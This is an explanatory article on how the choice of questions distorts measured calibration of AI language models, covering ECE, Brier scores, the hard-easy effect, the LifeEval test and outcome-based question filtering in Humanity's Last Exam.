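# How the choice of question set distorts measurements of AI model calibration

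## What a calibration score measures and why it depends on the questions

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen or the answers are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. A large language model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are correct. Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way by the mid-twentieth century, psychologists later ran the same check on human judgement, and AI researchers now run it on language models.

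Every calibration check needs a set of questions, and the score depends on that set as well as on the model. The same model can get a very different score on a different set.

### The measures

Overconfidence is the simplest of them: average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A negative value is underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write it as

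$$\text{overconfidence}(Q) = \text{conf}(Q) - \text{acc}(Q)$$

where $Q$ is a set of questions, $\text{conf}(Q)$ the mean confidence over that set and $\text{acc}(Q)$ the share of right answers. It is easy to skip over the $Q$, but neither term has a value until somebody has picked one.

A single difference can hide errors that cancel. A model that is far too sure of half its answers and far too unsure of the other half may come out at zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets round this by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each bin, with more weight on the fuller bins:

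$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin, $n_m$ is the number of answers in it and $n$ is the total number of answers. Ten bins of equal width are common but not required. Michael and colleagues, for example, add an eleventh bin for answers given with complete certainty. ECE tends to be too high on small samples, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

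The reliability diagram uses the same bins to plot how often the answers were right against their confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Overconfident answers fall below it and underconfident ones above. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few answers.

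*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), from the US Weather Bureau, includes an early calibration table, which groups 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. In every group above 20%, it rained less often than the lowest forecast in the group.

That paper is better known for the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

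$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always gives 50% gets 0.25. The original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so ran from 0 to 2, which means that figures on that scale need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.

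Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge or game it. Such a score is now called a strictly proper scoring rule, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) works out the general theory. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$ has an expected Brier score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Her choice of $p$ doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so stating a probability higher or lower than she believes worsens her expected score.

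Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, and eight are right. Each right answer contributes $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong one $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, so the Brier score is $(8 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.16$. All ten answers are in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is 0. If only six are right, the Brier score is $(6 \times 0.04 + 4 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.28$, and ECE and overconfidence are both 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

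Perfect calibration still left a Brier score of 0.16, because the confidence levels did not distinguish the two wrong answers from the right ones. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates this part of the score exactly from the part due to miscalibration. ECE does not include it. In Brier's own example, rain fell on three of ten occasions. Somebody who had said 30% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10, because the forecaster could tell some of the wet periods from the dry ones.

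The Brier score and ECE measure different things, and people do confuse them. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and treated a lower Brier score as better calibration. But in their results, Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 to 0.183) and a worse ECE (0.141 to 0.110). *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports both measures because a forecaster who separates the events that happen from those that don't can get a good Brier score while being overconfident.

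### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers test the calibration of language models on two kinds of questions. Some have known answers, such as science quiz or reading comprehension questions, and the probability is the model's confidence that its answer is right. Others are about future events, and the probability is the model's estimate of the chance that the answer will be "yes".

Many forecasting tests use events whose outcomes are already known, because waiting for new outcomes is slow. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* poses each question as of a past date, which must be after the model's training data ends. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gives the models only the question.

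When forecasts give the probability of "yes", a 5% forecast has to be read as 95% confidence in "no" to judge whether it is overconfident. On a reliability diagram of these probabilities, an overconfident forecaster's points therefore lie below the diagonal at the high end and above it at the low end.

There is also more than one way to get a number out of a model. The obvious one is to ask. ffrench-Constant and colleagues request a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explain in the prompt that 25 means a random guess among four options. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks in a follow-up message, after the model has answered. It also uses a method that skips the stated number. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers with access to those probabilities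 can read confidence from them directly. They ask the model whether its answer is true or false and compute

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

from the probabilities of those two words.

Another option is to use the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, but that probability depends on the text that comes before them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed and changed only the preceding text when measuring token probabilities. They tested 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. With only the bare question before the answer, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Changing the preceding text also changed whether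 stated or token confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the researchers measured confidence.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates confidence in one particular answer from the model's chance of solving the question. Suppose a model solves a question on 60% of tries and its confidence is 60%. The error is zero when confidence is compared with that chance, but the Brier score on single answers averages 0.24, entirely because the answers vary at random. Most published work on language models scores confidence against single answers.

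### Calibration over a population of questions

One answer with 80% confidence cannot be well or badly calibrated. It is right or it is wrong. The formal definition in Guo and colleagues is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where its confidence $\hat{P}$ equals $p$, its answer $\hat{Y}$ matches the truth $Y$ in a share $p$ of them. The probability is over a joint distribution of questions and true answers, which includes how often each kind of question appears. The person who assembles the questions sets that frequency in a test, and users set it in ordinary use. It doesn't depend on anything inside the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore call calibration a "population-level property". Gneiting and Raftery describe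 it as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes.

Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence, and is right on 95% of chemistry questions and 65% of history questions. On a test that is half chemistry and half history, it gets 80% right and looks perfectly calibrated. If the test is four-fifths chemistry, the model gets 89% right and is underconfident by 9 points, even though it treats each individual question exactly as before. If the test is four-fifths history, it gets 71% right and is overconfident by 9 points.

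Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they got only 79% of answers right, so on average they were overconfident by 9 points. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, but all but one were consistently underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam. The 9-point average therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a larger share of science trivia would have lowered it.

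In one of the six sets, the model estimates how likely each ready-made answer is to be correct, and about half of the answers are deliberately false. The set's designers therefore fixed the "accuracy" in the overconfidence formula in advance, at 52% for every model.

The 200 questions from ffrench-Constant and colleagues fall into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of specific words from well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there. One question in the last group asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The gap between confidence and accuracy differs from group to group. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst scorer, was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions and slightly underconfident on the unanswerable ones. All four groups are sensible to include in a stress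 test, but an overall score gives the unanswerable questions a quarter of the weight, and few users would ask questions in those proportions.

Because a calibration score depends on the questions used, a published score is weak grounds for trusting a model's stated confidence. Someone who reads "80% sure" beneath a legal or medical answer takes it as information about her own question, and software that acts on a model's output may use the same number to decide whether to go ahead or stop and ask. They can rely on that number only if the model is calibrated on the target population, meaning the full range of questions to which they will apply it. A low ECE on science trivia doesn't establish that. Often, no score is published at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results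 in none.

### Wrong population or small sample

A measured score can differ from the value over the target population because the question set is too small a sample of the right questions or because it represents the wrong population.

The ten answers from earlier show how a small sample can mislead. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated at 80% and the questions are unrelated. It will get exactly eight right only 30% of the time, and about one time in eight it will get six or fewer, which looks like overconfidence of at least 20 points. With 1,000 questions drawn at random from the target population, however, the share of right answers will be within about 2.5 points of 80% about 95% of the time.

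If the questions come from the wrong population, more questions of the same kind do not help. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact identity for the error of any sample average:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

$N$ is the population size and $n$ is the sample size. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity being averaged, and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between that quantity and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero. Without it, even a very small correlation can make the estimate much less accurate. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it to a large election survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters are about as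 accurate as a random sample of 400.

Overconfidence is also an average, of confidence minus correctness on each question, so the identity applies to it. Suppose the target population is a million questions, and a model gives 80% confidence on every one and gets 80% right. A benchmark uses 1,000 of them. If the correlation between a question being in the benchmark and the model getting it wrong is just 0.01, the benchmark will show overconfidence of nearly 13 points in a model that has none. The standard error for a random sample of that size is about 1.3 points. Meng describes the effect of enlarging a biased sample as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Here, taking 10,000 questions from the same skewed source would give the same 13 points with a narrower margin of error.

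The usual error bars account for a small sample but not for questions drawn from the wrong population, so someone has to compare the test questions with the intended use. *Confidence Bench* uses 200 questions, all in English, and cautions that its results may not carry over to other languages. Adding more English questions would narrow the error bars without showing how well a model is calibrated in other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measures calibration in African languages, separately for each pairing of model and language, and compares the results with English reference sets.

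## How the mix of easy and hard questions produces over- and underconfidence

A question set can misrepresent its target population by being harder or easier. Benchmarks tend to be hard, because a test that every model passes with a near-perfect score can't be used to compare them. A model's confidence usually changes less with difficulty than its accuracy does. On hard questions, its accuracy falls more than its confidence, so it looks overconfident. On easy questions, its accuracy rises more than its confidence, so the same model looks underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

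Suppose a model's confidence follows the rule

$$\text{confidence} = 0.40 + 0.50 \times \text{chance of being right}$$

Suppose a model averages 87.5% confidence on easy questions and gets 95% of them right, but averages 65% confidence on hard questions and gets half of them right. On a set that is 80% easy, its average confidence is 83% and its accuracy is 86%, so it appears underconfident by 3 points. On a set that is 80% hard, its average confidence is 69.5% and its accuracy is 59%, so it appears overconfident by 10.5 points.

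Under this rule, overconfidence is always 0.40 minus half the accuracy, so it reaches zero at 80% accuracy. Here, that happens when two-thirds of the questions are easy. The model would show no overconfidence on that set, although its confidence is 7.5 points too low on every easy question and 15 points too high on every hard one. ECE would reveal this miscalibration, with a value of 10 points, but it also depends on the mix. It is 9 points on the mostly easy set and 13.5 on the mostly hard one.

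In this example, the reliability diagram has the same two points whatever the mix, and only the number of answers behind each point changes. Real confidence is noisier, so changing the mix also moves the points. For example, a model might give 90% confidence on 70% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, and 60% confidence on the rest. Its 90% answers are right 91% of the time when four-fifths of the questions are easy, but only 67% of the time when four-fifths are hard, because most of the answers in that bin are then to hard questions, for which 90% confidence was too high. A correction fitted to the first set would leave the model badly overconfident on the second.

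### The effect in people

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the effect of question difficulty on over- and underconfidence. Studies of this kind use general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people. Participants pick an answer and rate their confidence in it from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. In the 1977 results, participants were overconfident on questions that people got right less than about 75% of the time and underconfident on easier ones, according to Juslin, Winman and Olsson's *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000).

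Two lines of research seemed to contradict each other, with one repeatedly finding that people's probability estimates were too cautious and the other that they were too extreme. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found both patterns in the same data, depending on which variable the data were sorted by. Its model explains both patterns using only a true judgement plus random error. This is a simpler explanation than the mental causes some psychologists looked for, such as a habit of searching memory for evidence that supports the chosen answer.

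Regression to the mean can make a person look overconfident or underconfident even when her thinking is unbiased, depending on how the questions are grouped. Suppose her inner judgement is exactly right, but the number she writes down is off by a random amount. Among the questions she marks 95%, the error has more often raised the number than lowered it, because there is little room for true values above 95%. She is therefore right on fewer than 95% of them and looks overconfident. If the questions are grouped by her true chance of being right instead, she looks underconfident on those where it is 95%, because the error can lower her number a long way but raise it only as far as 100%, which brings her average below 95%.

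### Eleven language models

Michael and colleagues think the same explanation applies to language models, namely that their confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. They preregistered their analysis plan and compared five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. Overconfidence averaged 9 points but varied widely between question sets.

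On science trivia, every model got between 91% and 98% of questions right, and most were underconfident. For example, GPT-o3 was 98% accurate but only 83% confident. On the law-school logic problems, average accuracy was 58.6% and the models were overconfident on average. But four models got 95% to 97% right, and the other seven got 29% to 45%. Those seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points, while the four strong models ranged from 4 points overconfident to 15 points underconfident. The same questions were easy for some models and very hard for others, so a benchmark's difficulty depends on the model.

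For the logic results, Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which all eleven models gave a usable reply, which cut the set from 230 questions to 86. If harder puzzles were more likely to produce broken or unfinished replies, the remaining questions are easier than the original test.

The sets also differ in more than difficulty. GPT-4o was 93% confident on true-or-false trivia and got 85% right, while on SAT reading questions it was 79% confident and got 93% right. A weak response to difficulty can't explain why it was more confident on the set where it did worse. The two sets also differed in subject, text length and number of options.

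### LifeEval

To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues wrote a new test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Its confidence should be close to 100% for a guess within 20 years when a man has already reached 80, and low for a guess within one year when the only information given is that the person is male.

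US government life tables supply the correct probability for any guess:

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here $k$ is the guessed age, $r$ the allowed radius, $a$ the age already reached and $s$ the sex. $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $a$ also reaches age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. LifeEval defines difficulty as 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve, which depends on the tables and not on any model's answers. It also scores each guess by its probability of being correct rather than as a hit or miss, which removes the luck of individual outcomes.

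At the 1-year radius, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year radius, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. So on a single kind of question, the same models were overconfident by 24.6 points when the questions were hardest and underconfident by 11.5 points when they were easiest. Between those two radii, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by 46, or about 0.56 points of confidence per point of true probability, compared with 0.50 in the made-up rule at the start of this section.

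The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as questions got harder. The table's "slope" column shows how many points of overconfidence a model gains for each extra point of difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls point for point as difficulty rises, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changes. The last column shows the share of answers in which another model judged that the reasoning clearly used specific values from the life tables.

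| Model | Type | Average confidence | True probability | Slope | Used table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
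| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

Even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8% on this test, and nearly all the models came close to that. Reasoning and chat models differed almost entirely in their confidence. Reasoning models had an average slope of 0.168 and an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.732 and 0.150 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 gave roughly the same confidence whether the radius was 1 year or 20, although the question stated the radius.

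Part of this gap could come from memory, since three of the five reasoning models often recalled values from the life tables. But the two Claude Sonnet models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 3 almost never did, and the Sonnet models' slopes are still well below those of the other three. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the answers with no sign of table values.

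All eleven models are now old, and some of the newer ones that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested break the usual pattern. The best models were underconfident on questions meant to be unanswerable. They stated 25% confidence, as for a random guess, but were right noticeably more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four groups of questions. When a model's confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, overconfidence rises as questions get harder, but a model that states low enough confidence can remain underconfident throughout.

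### Answer options change the difficulty

The same question becomes easier when the correct answer is on the page. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, put factual questions to nine models in two ways. In one the model had to produce the answer itself, and in the other it chose between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's results on the three question sets were:

| Question set | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
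|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| FaVIQ (medium) | 56.2% | 0.315 | 81.4% | 0.036 |
| TriviaQA (easy) | 89.7% | 0.071 | 95.6% | 0.083 |

Giving GPT-4o answer options on SimpleQA seemed to change its calibration from very poor to very good. ECE fell by 41 points, but accuracy also rose by 38 because the options made the questions easier. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, which is likely when ECE is this large, average confidence was about 80% without options and about 77% with them. The drop in ECE would then come mostly from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. Chhikara instead takes the drop as evidence that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, as it does in people.

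Some of that rise comes from guessing. A model that knows 35% of the answers and picks at random on the rest would get about 51% with four options. GPT-4o did better than that because it could recognise answers it couldn't produce, or because the wrong options, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, were easy to reject.

On the easy set, answer options made GPT-4o's ECE slightly worse. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but overconfidence can't explain all of the error. With 95.6% of answers right, overconfidence can account for at most 0.044 of the 0.083 ECE, even if the model was completely certain every time, so at least 0.039 must come from underconfidence. This fits the hard-easy effect, because the options further raised accuracy on questions that were already easy.

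People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from. A low ECE on a multiple-choice benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model is well calibrated when it has to come up with its own answers.

### When sorting by accuracy creates the effect

There is an old objection to results that compare separate tests. If researchers use a model's accuracy on a test to measure the test's difficulty, and also subtract that accuracy from the model's confidence to measure overconfidence, any chance error in accuracy affects both measurements. When the model scores low by chance, the test looks harder than it is and the model looks more overconfident than it is. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency.

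Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out when it happens. Let $d$ be the accuracy on a test and $f$ the average confidence. Across a series of tests,

$$\text{cov}(d, f-d) = \text{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) - \text{sd}(d)\bigr]$$

A hard-easy effect always appears when confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. This is nearly always the case, because accuracy is calculated from ones and zeros, while confidence is calculated from less extreme numbers. Even someone whose confidence exactly equals her chance of being right on every question will show the effect, as will someone who ignores the questions and writes down random numbers. Merkle concludes that the mere presence of a hard-easy effect doesn't show how good a judge is.

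The size of this artefact depends on the number of questions. If a perfectly calibrated model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly takes many 50-question tests, its scores will vary with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. On the half of the tests where it scores lower, it will look overconfident by about 4.5 points on average, and on the other half it will look underconfident by the same amount, although all the tests are equally hard. With 1,000 questions per test, this apparent miscalibration drops to about 1 point. The law-school set had 86 questions, which gives a chance error of around 5 points in each model's accuracy, too little to explain gaps of 26 to 55 points.

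The objection is more serious for the human studies, which mostly involved smaller gaps. Juslin and colleagues plotted overconfidence against accuracy for 17 samples of data from their own laboratory and found a slope of −0.63, a strong hard-easy effect. They then corrected for linear dependency and for the ends of the confidence scale, where random errors can only go one way. Each correction alone reduced the slope to about −0.4, and both together reduced it to −0.20, which was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error was ±0.27, though, so the corrected data are compatible with no effect and also with one three-quarters of the original size. Juslin and colleagues urge caution about combining the corrections.

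The two corrections also have different implications for anyone who relies on stated confidence. Linear dependency arises only in the analysis, so it doesn't affect users. Random error in turning a judgement into a number is an artefact when studying whether human thinking is biased, but it is an ordinary calibration error for someone deciding whether to trust an "80% sure".

Several designs avoid the shared error. LifeEval takes both difficulty and the true probability from life tables, and a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of exactly zero on it. Chhikara compares the same questions in different formats, so there is no need to sort them by results. The questions in an ordinary test can be split at random, with one half used to estimate how hard the test is and the other half to measure overconfidence, a method Juslin and colleagues took from a 1999 study. Difficulty can also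 be estimated from other people's or other models' errors, but the law-school problems show that what is hard for one model may be easy for another.

### Comparing languages at equal difficulty

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, published in November 2026, is based on that last method. Earlier comparisons across languages mostly compared a model's calibration directly on the same questions translated into each language. But models get far fewer questions right in African languages, so a worse calibration score there might come from weaker confidence estimates or just from the questions being harder in those languages.

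The main test has 500 four-option exam questions, which professional translators put into 16 African languages. Seven models got about half as many right in those languages as in English. On the full set, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. A second comparison uses only the hardest English questions, ranked by how many of up to 5,226 other models got them wrong. Questions are added for each model, hardest first, until its English accuracy matches its accuracy in the African languages. Compared with this harder English set, average ECE in the African languages was 0.09 lower. The models had answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly.

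The same answers in African languages look much worse calibrated than the English answers, or somewhat better, depending on which English questions are used for comparison. Neither comparison shows whether the models' confidence is less reliable in African languages. The full comparison also reflects differences in question difficulty. The matched comparison uses a broad range of African-language questions but only those English questions that most models get wrong, which may be misleading as well as hard.

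### Do ranking measures avoid the problem?

Some researchers prefer to measure only whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, usually with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

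AUROC is less sensitive in one respect, since it does not depend directly on the proportion of right answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Dropping correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched left that gap almost unchanged.

Dropping the easy questions, however, lowers AUROC. On the hardest tenth of the English questions it was only 0.54, below the African figure. Much of the AUROC on a mixed set comes from higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, and that difference shrinks when the easy ones are removed. For the model from the start of this section, AUROC falls from 0.80 on the set that is 80% easy to 0.65 on the set that is 80% hard. On hard questions alone it is 0.50, because the model gives them all the same confidence.

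The study therefore also compares the languages within ten bands of questions with equal difficulty in English. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remains, depending on how the bands are weighted and whose errors define difficulty. However, questions matched on English difficulty are not equally difficult in other languages, such as Wolof. The African-language questions were still harder for the models in almost every band, and accuracy on a question in English correlated only weakly (0.35) with accuracy on its translations.

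*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports contrary evidence from tests of five models on general knowledge, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. Accuracy fell steadily as the questions became more specialised, but AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 74% to 64% to 45%, while its AUROC went from 0.71 to 0.62 to 0.67. The much smaller Ministral-3-3B's accuracy fell from 40% to 36% to 22%, while its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.72 to 0.74.

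Kapikiran and colleagues describe these AUROCs as broadly stable, which overstates their stability. Each is the best result from nine methods of measuring confidence, picked separately for each model and question set. If the method stays fixed (asking the model whether its own answer is true), GPT-4.1 still ranges from 0.62 to 0.71 and Ministral from 0.57 to 0.67. Their results do show that AUROC has no simple relationship with average accuracy. This doesn't contradict the African-language study, because a specialised exam can have a low average score and still contain a wide spread of easy and hard questions, whereas selecting the hardest tenth of a test removes that spread.

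AUROC doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence value leaves it unchanged. In the African languages, a standard recalibration cut the average ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 without changing how the answers ranked by confidence. Both before and after recalibration, a model that had to keep its error rate as low as in English could answer only about 7.5% of the questions.

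## What happens when questions are kept because someone got them wrong

The African-language study identified hard English questions by counting how many other models had got them wrong. Benchmark designers often do something similar, testing draft questions on existing models and discarding the ones those models answer correctly. A model can lower its confidence on a hard subject because the subject is clear from the question, but the question doesn't show that other models got it wrong. Choosing questions this way is selection on the outcome, and it can make a model look badly overconfident even if its confidence is accurate over the full set of questions before selection.

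### The selection formula

Take all the answers that a calibrated model gives with confidence $p$, so that a share $p$ of them are right. Let $S$ mean "this question stays in the set". Some of the right answers stay and some of the wrong ones do, and the share of right answers among those that stay is

$$P(\text{true} \mid S) = \frac{p\,P(S \mid \text{true})}{p\,P(S \mid \text{true}) + (1-p)\,P(S \mid \text{false})}$$

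Both selection probabilities refer to questions with that same confidence $p$. For forecasts, "true" means that the event happened. Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, the result equals $p$ only if right and wrong answers are equally likely to stay. The formula is easier to use with odds:

$$\text{odds after selection} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(S \mid \text{true})}{P(S \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. Model B tries the same questions and fails on 180 of the 900 that A got right and 80 of the 100 that A got wrong. If a designer keeps only the 260 questions B failed, A is right on 180 of them, or 69%, and now looks overconfident by 21 points. The filter kept 20% of the questions A got right and 80% of those it got wrong, which cut the odds of A being right by a factor of four, from 9:1 to 2.25:1.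 A is right on 97% of the 740 discarded questions, so it would look underconfident by 7 points there.

Model B's failures help predict model A's for two reasons. Some questions are harder than A's 90% confidence suggests, and these are likely to be hard for B too. Models also learn from much the same text and pick up some of the same false beliefs. If A's confidence already accounted for everything B's failures could reveal, keeping only the questions B got wrong would not distort A's measured calibration.

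The size of the distortion depends on the confidence level. With the same filter, answers given with 99% confidence would be right 96% of the time, but answers given with 67% confidence would be right only 33% of the time. On a reliability diagram, a perfectly calibrated model's points would fall below the diagonal, with the largest gap near 67% confidence.

If the designer keeps only the questions that model A got wrong and scores those same answers, A's accuracy is zero at every confidence level. Its measured overconfidence then equals its average confidence on those questions, however well calibrated it was on the original set.

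### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created because leading models scored close to perfect on older tests. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question that needed an exact answer qualified only if several leading models all got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question qualified only if at most one model got it right. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes and made more than 70,000 submissions. About 13,000 met these conditions and went on to human reviewers.

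Suppose one of those models had given 80% confidence on all 70,000 submissions and got 80% right. It would have made 14,000 errors, and (ignoring the multiple-choice exception) all 13,000 surviving questions would be ones it got wrong. Though perfectly calibrated on the submissions, it would have zero accuracy on the surviving questions and look overconfident by 80 percentage points. The calibration errors that Phan and colleagues first reported ranged from 73% to 89%. Those models may well have been very overconfident on the submissions too, but these figures don't show whether they were.

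The calibration error here differs slightly from ECE. It squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Root-mean-square calibration error is never lower than expected calibration error (ECE) when both use the same bins. When accuracy is close to zero, the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is close to the bin's average confidence, so an error of 89% means little more than that the model typically stated about 89% confidence.

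Newer models are much more accurate. The most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scores 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. The table shows some other models, with the calibration error each would have had if it had claimed complete certainty on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
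| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 29 points lower than Nova Pro's, and its accuracy is 42 points higher. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, spread evenly over the answers, average confidence was about 84% for Nova Pro and 97% for Gemini. In that case, Gemini's calibration error was lower, despite its higher confidence, only because it got more questions right.

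The number of submissions gives a rough lower bound on Gemini's overconfidence. Gemini gets 54% of the final questions wrong. If it did about as badly on all 13,000 that passed the filter, it would make about 7,000 errors. It would then be wrong on at least 10% of the 70,000 submissions, even if it got every discarded question right. If its confidence averaged 97% on the submissions, it would be overconfident by at least 7 points. The filter therefore can't account for all of its overconfidence, but a user would need to be much more cautious if the gap were 51 points than if it were 7.

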